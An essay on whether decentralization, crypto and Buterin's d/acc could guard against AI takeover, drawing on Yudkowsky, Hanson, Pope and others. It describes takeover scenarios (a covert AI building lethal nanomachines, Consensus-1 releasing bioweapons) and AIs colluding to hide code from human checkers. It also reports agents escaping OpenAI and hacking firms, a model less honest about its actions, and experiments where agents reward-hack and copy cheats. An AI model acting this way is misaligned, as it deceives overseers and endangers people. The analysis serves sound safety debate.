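# Decentralization and Crypto as a Defense Against AI Takeover: Yudkowsky on Bankless and Buterin's d/acc

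## What Yudkowsky said on Bankless

Decentralization means spreading control of a system among many parties so that none of them can direct it alone. Cryptocurrencies, the best-known example, run on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep and no single party can alter. Some people in the cryptocurrency world hope that decentralization could also protect humanity from an AI takeover, in which one or more AIs gain control of the world against human wishes. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has built a program called d/acc around defensive and decentralized technology. In February 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, presented a view on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that gives little reason for such hopes.

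Yudkowsky was talking about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human, and humanity as a whole, at all mental tasks. He explained the idea with examples from markets and chess. An ordinary investor cannot expect to beat the market's price for Microsoft stock, and no human can find a better move than the one a top chess engine picks. A superintelligence would have that kind of edge over all of humanity, on every subject. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In Yudkowsky's account, a misaligned AI, one that pursues other goals, would be indifferent to people and would use the atoms in their bodies and farms for something else.

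### The episode and the missing crypto segment

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman host Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast whose audience is largely crypto investors. Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the show's first episode on AI, came out on 20 February as episode 159 and runs for an hour and 38 minutes. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, and started the online forum LessWrong. The hosts had not expected such bleak answers and opened the published episode with a warning to listeners.

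Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky took listeners' questions in a live audio session on Twitter. Rob Bensinger corrected the faulty early transcripts of both recordings. He cut the first 15 minutes of the Twitter session, which he said were mostly advertisements and announcements and did not include Yudkowsky speaking.

Nobody in either transcript asks Yudkowsky whether crypto could guard against a superintelligence. The hosts had planned to end the episode with a segment on crypto, the metaverse and AI, but by then Adams thought it pointless. He did describe one planned question, whether people in crypto should worry about building property rights and programmable money that AIs could later use against humans. Adams guessed that the answer would be yes, and that it would make no difference to the outcome. He immediately went on to ask what a young listener should do with their life, so Yudkowsky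 never gave an opinion on the crypto question.

When crypto came up, the discussion was about money and skills. Yudkowsky thanked the donors, said that MIRI was holding its last very large crypto gift until it found a helpful use for it, and advised people who had succeeded in crypto against founding their own research organizations. He also said that people "in crypto" who are good at breaking things might turn to breaking AI systems. Bensinger took this to mean cryptography, the science of codes and secure communication, because Yudkowsky mentioned "cryptographical systems" a moment later. One reader of the transcript took it to mean cryptocurrency. On either reading, Yudkowsky was recommending a habit of mind and was not talking about blockchains.

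### Answers about who builds and owns AI

Yudkowsky's view of decentralization has to be inferred from his answers to other questions. Adams came closest to the subject when he asked, crediting the question to his ten-year-old self, why we don't build a lot of good AIs to fight the bad ones. "Nobody knows how to create any good AIs at all," Yudkowsky replied. He expected the first very powerful AI to be misaligned and to kill everybody before anybody learned to do better, rather than a world of 20 good AIs into which somebody brings an evil one. Bankless later offered the episode as a digital collectible, *We're All Gonna Die*, with artwork generated from those 19 seconds of the recording. A tenth of the proceeds went to MIRI.

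That answer depends on how quickly AI improves. In the scenario Yudkowsky described, a lab's AI becomes good enough to write a better AI, which writes a better one still (recursive self-improvement). The resulting AI is so far ahead of everything else that no other AI can fight it, and it has no reason to reveal itself. It emails orders to laboratories that make DNA and proteins, pays an unsuspecting person to mix what they send, and ends up with microscopic machines that kill everyone at the same moment.

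Adams also asked why everyone building AI could not agree to be careful. Yudkowsky replied that politicians respond to the fear of terrorists getting AI first, when in his view "it doesn't matter who gets it first." He compared AI to a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from laundry detergent. In his analogy, the ingredients are everywhere and a modest heap of them produces gold. But above some size, which nobody can calculate, the heap ignites the atmosphere no matter who owns it.

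Yudkowsky was harshest about the founding of OpenAI. Years earlier he had gone to a conference on AI risk that Elon Musk also attended, and had hoped that powerful people were starting to take notice. OpenAI came out of that conference with a plan to develop AI in the open, which he thought was close to the worst possible response. In his view, its founders had treated the danger as one of secret elites getting hold of AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. Musk had likened AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said OpenAI's remedy was to put "a demon summoning circle in every household." By 2023 OpenAI had turned to selling its technology, which he considered an improvement, but not enough of one.

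Yudkowsky argued that even a success would be fragile. A careful team could align a powerful AI by capping how much computation it could spend on a problem, then use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that turns the world's graphics chips into Rubik's cubes, though he added that nobody should try this. Someone else could steal or copy the AI, remove the caps and destroy the world with it. They wouldn't need to steal it if its weights were open, meaning that its trained parameters had been released for anyone to run or modify.

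Hoffman concluded that open sharing leads to doom and the knowledge must therefore stay private. Yudkowsky replied that open-sourcing was "a less dignified path straight off the edge", but that keeping everything closed and in the right hands "will also kill you." Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. On the podcast he used "dignified" to describe doing what one can even when it will probably fail. He said that if he were put in charge of OpenAI, he would rename it ClosedAI, end the publicity, try to get out of the deal with Microsoft and look for systems that are easier to align, though he expected the world to end anyway.

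Yudkowsky preferred secrecy to openness as the lesser evil. When Hoffman asked what he would do if he had power over AI research for the 2020s, he said he would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and gather the scientists on an island. But he was not arguing for central control of AI, because he did not believe that any company or government could own a superintelligence and be safe from it.

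### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never laid these answers out as a formal argument on the show. Put in order, they come to this:

1. A superintelligence could take over the world even if the rest of humanity resisted.
2. Nobody knows how to align one, so any superintelligence that people build with present methods will be misaligned.
3. This ignorance is a gap in the science, and it affects a company, a state and a volunteer collective alike.
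4. One takeover is enough, and nobody survives to learn from the mistake.

By this reasoning, changing who owns the AI, or how many people own it, does not remove the danger, because it does not align the AI. Each additional builder also adds another chance for something to go wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how extra builders add up. Suppose that 20 developers each build a superintelligence, and that each runs a 5% risk of a fatal failure. One developer avoids disaster with probability 0.95, and all 20 avoid it with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one fatal failure is then

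1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%, against 5% for a lone developer. To bring the total back down to 5%, each of the 20 would have to cut its own risk to about 0.26%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Yudkowsky gave none like them.

The sum rests on two assumptions. The first is that the failures are independent. If all 20 developers used the same method with the same hidden flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and the total would fall back to 5%. Real developers share many techniques and much of their training data, so a realistic figure would lie between 5% and the original total. The second assumption is that one failure is enough to be fatal. If the other AIs could contain four failures out of five, each developer's fatal risk would drop to 1% and the total to about 18%. The total therefore depends heavily on whether AIs can restrain one another. The economist Robin Hanson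 came on the show that April to offer a less grim view, in Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023).

The illustration suits a moderate better than it suits Yudkowsky. If each developer had a 95% chance of causing disaster, adding a second would raise the total risk only from 95% to 99.75%, so the number of developers hardly matters to someone that pessimistic. It matters a great deal to people who think alignment usually works, so the second premise is the one to test.

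### Can anyone build a good AI?

Yudkowsky supported the premise mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet it produced people who for most of history did not know what a gene was, and who now use condoms and like ice cream, which suits their inherited tastes better than any food their ancestors could find. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score. He expected the same gap between what the training rewards and what the system ends up pursuing. He doubted that anyone could get a powerful AI to do even a task with no moral subtleties, such as copying a strawberry cell for cell, without wrecking the world as a side effect. He thought researchers would manage it given 50 years and unlimited retries, but he did not expect them to get a second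 try.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long reply in 2023. His main objection was that evolution acts on the genome, which governs how a brain learns but hardly affects what it learns, whereas gradient descent directly shapes what an AI system learns. Because each human generation learns its values afresh, he argued, comparing ancient and modern humans means comparing learners with different upbringings, while the question for alignment is how one trained system behaves in new situations. Pope added that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reinforce, while an AI encounters human values throughout its training text.

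Pope also said that people seek out ice cream because their brains register a reward when they eat it. He concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but admitted that this is hard when they use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. On the strawberry example, he said no parent could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries. He expected broad goals, such as following instructions or avoiding disruption, to be easier to instil because human writing is full of examples of them.

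Yudkowsky answered Pope's post in the comments. He found it long and asked for its strongest point. Pope named a passage on self-improvement and said he would most like a response on evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had misread him on self-improvement, and that he had meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. He did not address the evolution objection in that reply. Pope added the correction to his post but still thought the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky also complained that Pope had criticized an off-the-cuff talk for a lay audience when Yudkowsky had a written list of his reasons. Pope pointed out that he had criticized an item on that list months before.

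Pope seems to have the better argument on the evolution analogy, since evolution and AI training do act on different things. But this supports decentralization less than one might expect. One reader asked Pope what would happen if someone chose to reward an AI for bad actions. His argument is about builders who want an aligned AI and work carefully to make one, and the more builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them won't do so.

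Yudkowsky has continued to face the complaint about analogies. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and offer no theory that data could refute. The events of 2026 do provide some data, at least on whether the leading laboratories can align their current models.

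In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than the previous model about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two sister models the week before.

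OpenAI's tests caught the fault, and the company gave up a product because of it. That is more restraint than Yudkowsky credited the laboratories with in 2023, when he described them as storming ahead whatever their safety teams found. But OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers, had still made a model more capable and, by the company's own measures, less honest. On Bankless, Yudkowsky said friends had told him that OpenAI researchers were very worried in private and said they could not be that worried in public. By September 2026, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, was describing the model's failings in a newspaper interview.

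Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagrees with the pessimists. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as believing that AI can be built safely and promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. This evidence supports the claim that developers cannot yet align their best models reliably. It cannot confirm that every superintelligence would be misaligned, because none of it concerns a superintelligence. The weaker claim is enough for the arithmetic above, in which a small risk from each developer adds up as the number of developers grows.

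### From despair of politics to a call for a halt

If a superintelligence would be unsafe in anyone's hands, the remaining option is for nobody to build one until somebody knows how to align it. On Bankless, Yudkowsky saw no way to bring that about. He said anyone hoping for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem." He argued that a ban would have to cover the whole world, including North Korea, and asked how the United States and China would ever sign a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if Russia built too large a cluster of chips. He thought any hope would come from a technical idea.

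Within weeks he publicly called for such a ban. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that this did not go nearly far enough, and proposed an international ban on large training runs. By 2025 policy had become a main part of his message. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, say that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. The book published that September applies its warning to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet". The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes that passage and reports that Yudkowsky and his co-author call for a global shutdown. It also lists military strikes on rogue data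 centers among the measures he has urged.

His diagnosis barely changed in those years, but he became willing to campaign for a remedy he had thought out of reach. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) reports him saying that someone has to describe what is happening "and then see how the world responds", which is close to the reason he gave for going on Bankless. A halt does need some central authority to find the large chip clusters and stop people from using them, but the power to forbid superintelligence doesn't give anyone the right to own one.

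The most recent statement is a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), dated 16 September 2026, for the anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies, with swarms of them coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In 2023 Yudkowsky had predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people, and had doubted that people would learn much from small disasters. The summer's incidents were a small test of that doubt. Afterwards, OpenAI decided to shelve a model and governments discussed limits.

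That September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China over an international slowdown. Lifland would have development resume only if those talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed.

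## Could many AIs keep one another in check?

A halt would be less urgent if AIs could restrain one another, because any AI that tried to seize the world would have to contend with all the others. Yudkowsky dismissed a version of this idea on Bankless, saying that nobody knows how to build the good AIs it requires. Robin Hanson, who had been debating him for over a decade, makes an argument that depends less on AIs being good. He thinks people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that AIs could have similar reasons to keep the peace.

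### Hanson's case for a crowded field

Hanson had not yet heard Yudkowsky's episode when he came on Bankless in April 2023, but he knew the scenario well and broke it into its assumptions. An AI no better than many others is given the task of improving itself and finds a method that beats everyone else's. The method is a single large advance, although most innovation accumulates in small steps. It works on nearly every kind of task and keeps working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude, whereas most improvements are narrow and soon run out. The owners, who are supposed to be testing the system, notice nothing. The AI turns from a tool into an agent with plans, its goals change until it has no use for people, and it outgrows the rest of the world without developing any internal conflicts. Hanson thought these assumptions somewhat unlikely, and the combination of them quite unlikely.

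The assumptions are not independent, though. Hanson acknowledged that a sudden enough improvement would also explain why the owners failed to notice. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a sudden improvement is possible.

Hanson expects a world more like the present economy. His Quillette essay from the same month, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), describes many organizations supplying many AIs, with law and competition pressing each organization to make its AIs behave well. Makers and their customers suffer most of the harm from a misaligned AI, so they have good reason to test for misalignment. On the podcast he added that most AIs would do narrow jobs, and that a route planner is unlikely to turn into an agent with ambitions. If an AI did start to go wrong and its owners noticed in time, they could use thousands of comparable AIs against it.

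Change that Hanson calls gradual can still be very fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the world economy may one day double every few months, instead of about every fifteen years as it does now.

Hanson argued that AIs would leave humans alone for much the same reason that working people don't kill retirees and take their savings, even though they would probably win. The same laws protect everybody's property, he said, and after one such seizure each group would wonder who was next. AIs that relied on those laws to keep the peace with each other would therefore have reason to respect human savings too. He also doubted that AIs would unite against people, because political coalitions are unstable. A future conflict might set humans and AIs who are good with words against humans and AIs who are good with shapes. Hoffman thought that competition for resources would make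 a split between humans and robots much more likely.

Hanson expected AIs to win most of the economic contest fairly, leaving humans to live on their investments, and he compared people to horses after the arrival of the car. He also thought a war between humans and robots was far more likely than a takeover by a single AI, and he acknowledged in the Quillette essay that a violent revolution by AIs and their allies could kill most people.

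Ben Goertzel has deliberately tried to create a field of many AIs. He is a computer scientist and former director of research at the institute that became MIRI, and he founded SingularityNET, a blockchain marketplace where AI programs from different makers can sell their services. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Joel Pitt accept that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities), but suggest ways to improve the odds. One is to raise a community of AIs with similar ethics, so that if one goes wrong the others can correct it. Unlike Hanson's version, this depends on giving the AIs good values. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can do that for one AI, nobody can do it for a community either.

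### A deal that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky had already argued against a balance of power in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He predicted that 20 superintelligences with different goals, sharing a world with humanity, would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity." Each side of a bargain needs some assurance that the other will keep it. Superintelligences might get that assurance by examining one another's code. Humans cannot reliably do this, so they would be left out.

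He gave an example in which people use one AI to check another. The first AI designs microscopic machines, and its secret goal is to make only staples. The second approves or rejects the designs, and its secret goal is to make only paperclips. The designer's plans contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker can see this offer but the human overseers cannot, so the checker approves the design. The AIs cooperate despite their opposed goals, without exchanging any message that a human could recognize as a conspiracy.

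This objection does not depend on a sudden leap by one AI. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from a world like the one Hanson expects, with many AIs of similar ability and no lab far ahead, and argues that the AIs would still ally against humans.

Hanson's comparison to retirees is the best available answer, but it is weaker than it looks. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many of the retired are their parents, whereas no AI expects to become a human. Groups have also kept the peace among themselves while robbing outsiders. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African delegates present, and went on respecting most of one another's property. Even if very capable AIs would want property rights of some kind, as Guive Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property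 Rights* (2026), they might want them only for one another.

Yudkowsky's argument is also weak at the step where the AIs verify each other's promises. Today's AI systems are enormous arrays of numbers that their makers cannot read well, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence could read another one well enough to trust it. If an AI keeps rewriting itself, a promise checked in one version might not bind the next. If verification fails, the AIs would have to watch each other, and some might gain by siding with humans. So it remains unclear whether the AIs could make such a deal. Hanson's argument offers reasons for AIs to keep peace among themselves, but it doesn't establish that the peace would include people.

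### What Ethereum's experience suggests

Vitalik Buterin doubts that a balance among AIs would last. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he uses the term "polytheistic AI" for a plan to have many AIs of similar power, so that none dominates. He finds the idea attractive, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that every political theory formed before superintelligence would favor it over building one all-powerful AI. But he considers it unstable, partly because of what he saw at Ethereum.

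Ethereum's users secure its blockchain by staking, which means locking up coins that they lose if they break the rules. Each staker runs a program called a client. Independent teams write several competing clients so that a bug in one does not bring down the whole network. As eth2book's *Technical Overview* explains, this works only if no client becomes too popular. Ethereum treats a block as final once stakers with two-thirds of the staked coins have endorsed it. A faulty client with less than a third of the network cannot disrupt that process, but one with more than two-thirds can make the network finalize an incorrect chain.

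In January 2022, a client called Prysm had a share of about 68%. Ethereum's designers had set heavier penalties for stakers who fail at the same time as many others, which made the most popular client the riskiest one to run. Ethereum's developers also campaigned for stakers to switch. *Run the majority client at your own peril* (Feist, 2022) warned that a bug in a majority client could cost stakers everything and urged them to choose a less popular one. In November 2023, Buterin reported that Prysm's share had fallen from above 70% to under 45%. He credited deliberate, coordinated effort rather than an automatic market process.

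Prysm's share kept falling, but another client, Lighthouse, took its place. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* uses data from a service that passes blocks to stakers. During 2025, the share of slots (the short intervals in which stakers add blocks) going to proposers who used only Prysm fell from 28% to 14%, while Lighthouse's share rose from 26% to 39%. When a bug hit Prysm, about 23% of the network dropped out and the rest kept running. U.Today reported that Lighthouse then had about 48% of the network by one count, so the same bug in Lighthouse could have stopped Ethereum from finalizing blocks.

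The episode shows that diversity can work as intended, and that somebody has to keep defending it. Conditions on Ethereum were favorable because stakers could switch clients, the penalties gave them a reason to, and the rival teams all wanted the network to survive. Buterin worries that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no outside force will be able to restore the balance among them if it is lost. Even a stable balance would not satisfy him, because he thinks humans would then end up as pets.

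### How a small lead can grow

Buterin's other reason is the speed of improvement. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, whoever makes a sudden leap can then find the remaining improvements before anyone else.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0. Under equal exponential growth the leader stays 1.1 times as capable as the follower forever. Now suppose instead that each grows at a rate equal to its size squared, as it might if a better AI were also better at making improvements. An AI that starts at size x₀ then has, at time t, the size

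x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

For most of this period the race looks close. Then the leader pulls away rapidly, and under the formula its size becomes infinite just after time 0.9. No real system could grow that much, since chips and electricity would run short. The formula also leaves out followers' ability to copy what leaders discover, which would tend to narrow the gap. Hanson expects many small, shared innovations, which amounts to a bet that copying and practical limits will matter more than the feedback.

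Although the table doesn't show it, the follower always reaches each level of capability about 0.09 time units after the leader. By the end, that same delay is long enough for an elevenfold difference in capability.

That affects how to read the evidence on open-weight models, which are the most likely basis for a widely shared counterweight to the big laboratories. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capability, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Estimates depend on the test, and *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot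 prepare for as easily.

These figures support Hanson's view so far, because no public model has pulled far ahead of the others. But they leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep for internal use, and a three-month lag would be much more dangerous if AI were improving a hundred times faster. Having a model's weights also doesn't give anyone the computing power to run as many copies as a large company can.

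### Experiments with AI agents in groups

Studies of today's AI agents offer some evidence on how AIs behave when they can see and judge one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

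Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

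Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

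The most relevant experiment on AIs policing one another had agents reviewed by a copy of the same model. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejecting them did not stop other agents from learning to cheat. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabeled records and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

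Vaid's experiments provide little evidence about Yudkowsky's fear of a deal among superintelligences, because the agents did not bargain and had nothing to gain by shielding a cheater. The reviewer's strictness also shows that copies of one model don't automatically cover for each other. The experiments involved one narrow kind of task, usually with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Still, a single bad example was often enough to corrupt the other agents, which is a reason to doubt that when one AI goes wrong, most of the others will still be sound enough to stop it.

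Teams that mix different models might resist cheating better. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But none of Vaid's live teams mixed models from different companies, so the experiments don't show whether a few agents like Opus 5.5 could have kept the others honest. Its result may also not hold in other settings. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

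## Buterin's d/acc and the case for defense

Vitalik Buterin puts more hope in making attacks fail, whoever launches them, than in deterring them through a balance of power among AIs. Fortune (2023) described him as the man who created Ethereum at 19 and had since moved into broader questions about technology. He set out his program in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, was among those who gave feedback on it.

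Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be very harmful. But he denies that markets will choose the right technologies on their own. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He was answering effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. He named his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. "Differential" comes from the older idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones.

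### Why defense suits free societies

The offense-defense balance is how easy a given technology makes it to attack compared with defending. Buterin's favorite example of a place where defense is easy is Switzerland. The Swiss leave much power to their cantons and settle major questions by referendum, and he thinks this was possible partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. He says government turned out very differently on the open Eurasian steppe.

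Technology can provide some of the protection that mountains do. If computers are hard to break into, the police have less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to confine people who might spread a disease. Buterin had also seen how badly communities without a central authority handle punishment. He once persuaded Gitcoin, a crowdfunding scheme for Ethereum projects, to let donors pay to reduce the money that a project received, and many users hated it. Protection avoids that problem because it works without anyone having to agree on who the attacker is.

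Buterin divides defense into four fields. His example of physical defense is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. In biology, he set up a fund called Balvi with money from a windfall of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. The fund pays for work on air filters, vaccines and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air. For cyber defense, he points to the separate security chip in many phones, which can protect secrets even after someone has hacked the rest of the phone. For information, he likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter that attaches corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones.

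Blockchains belong mainly to cyber defense. Buterin describes them as a "shared hard drive" on which people can keep money and run organizations without relying on a company that might change the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs add privacy by letting someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a citizen could use the digital signature in a passport to prove that they come from a certain country and have not already voted, without revealing their name. Thousands of people have used Zupass, an application of this kind, to show that they held a ticket to an event. These tools protect people from snooping, fraud and powerful middlemen, but they don't help align an AI.

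### What the program leaves open

Buterin's view of the danger is close to Yudkowsky's. He writes that a superintelligence could leave no survivors and that "even Mars may not be safe." He argues that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and that humans occupy those resources and pose a threat to it. He adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting humans that would hold up in unexpected situations. He is much less certain than Yudkowsky that this will end in disaster, but after describing his four fields of defense, he admits that the program "does not yet address the big elephant in the room", meaning superintelligence.

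One common proposal is for a single international body to build superintelligence and keep everyone else from doing so. Buterin ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran three polls on each of three platforms, with a company, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

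Buterin acknowledges that the samples were small, and people who answer his polls probably distrust central power more than most. The question also presented a worldwide delay as a simple choice, though enforcing one might itself require a powerful central body. The polls are better evidence against the monopoly than for any particular way of delaying AI.

Buterin would prefer that humans merge with AI. This would start with tools that keep a person involved at every step, such as a drawing program in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the delay between a thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might copy their minds onto computers. Buterin argues that somebody will build a superintelligence sooner or later unless a world government watches every small group with a few graphics chips. Unaided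 people, he argues, could not keep up with it. He also thinks frequent human feedback would make an AI less likely to act on plans of its own.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspects that merging with AI is a vain hope, and Buterin's own essay gives a reason to doubt it. Buterin dismisses the world of Star Trek, where humans command much smarter computers, because societies that let the computers decide would outcompete it. Merged minds would face the same pressure, because the brain would still be slow and a rival could do without it. Copying the whole mind onto a computer might solve this, but that technology is the furthest away.

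### The test against AI 2027

A more direct test of d/acc came in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called AI 2027 with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending, the Americans slow down to make their AI's reasoning readable, and humanity survives. In the other, they wrongly believe they have solved alignment and keep racing. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

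Buterin answered in July with an essay, *My response to AI 2027*. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces the full text with comments from Kokotajlo and other readers. Buterin thought AI would take longer than the scenario allowed, but he accepted its pace and its misaligned AI for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. The same scenario has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he asked why people with such advanced medicine would still be so easy to infect.

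He put rough numbers on the biological case. Better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Sensors that tell people at once that they are infected could cut it by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by one and a half. Multiplied together, these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An epidemic dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, is usually estimated to cause 12 to 18 new infections per case where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to between 0.7 and 1. But Buterin estimates the combined effect of his measures at perhaps 10 to 20 times, and at the low end measles would still spread. The calculation also matters less if an attacker releases a germ in many places at once and doesn't need people to pass it on. Buterin accepts that an AI-run biological war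 would be extremely dangerous, and that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones. He hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose.

These protections would achieve little if Consensus-1 already ran the police, could hack every security system, or could persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin therefore wants local control of physical security. He thinks software will eventually favor the defender, because developers could use AI to find a program's flaws before release. As evidence, he cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI compile, but he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. To counter persuasion, he wants each person to have an AI loyal to them on their own device, slightly weaker than Consensus-1. If time were short, it would be enough to equip politicians,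 officials and key company staff.

Buterin concludes that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous even if its makers mean well, because nobody else will be able to resist it if it turns out to be misaligned. He still favors slowing down AI development, and thinks a treaty on the most advanced chips would be the least intrusive way to do so. But he wants other parties to stay close enough to the leader to build defenses.

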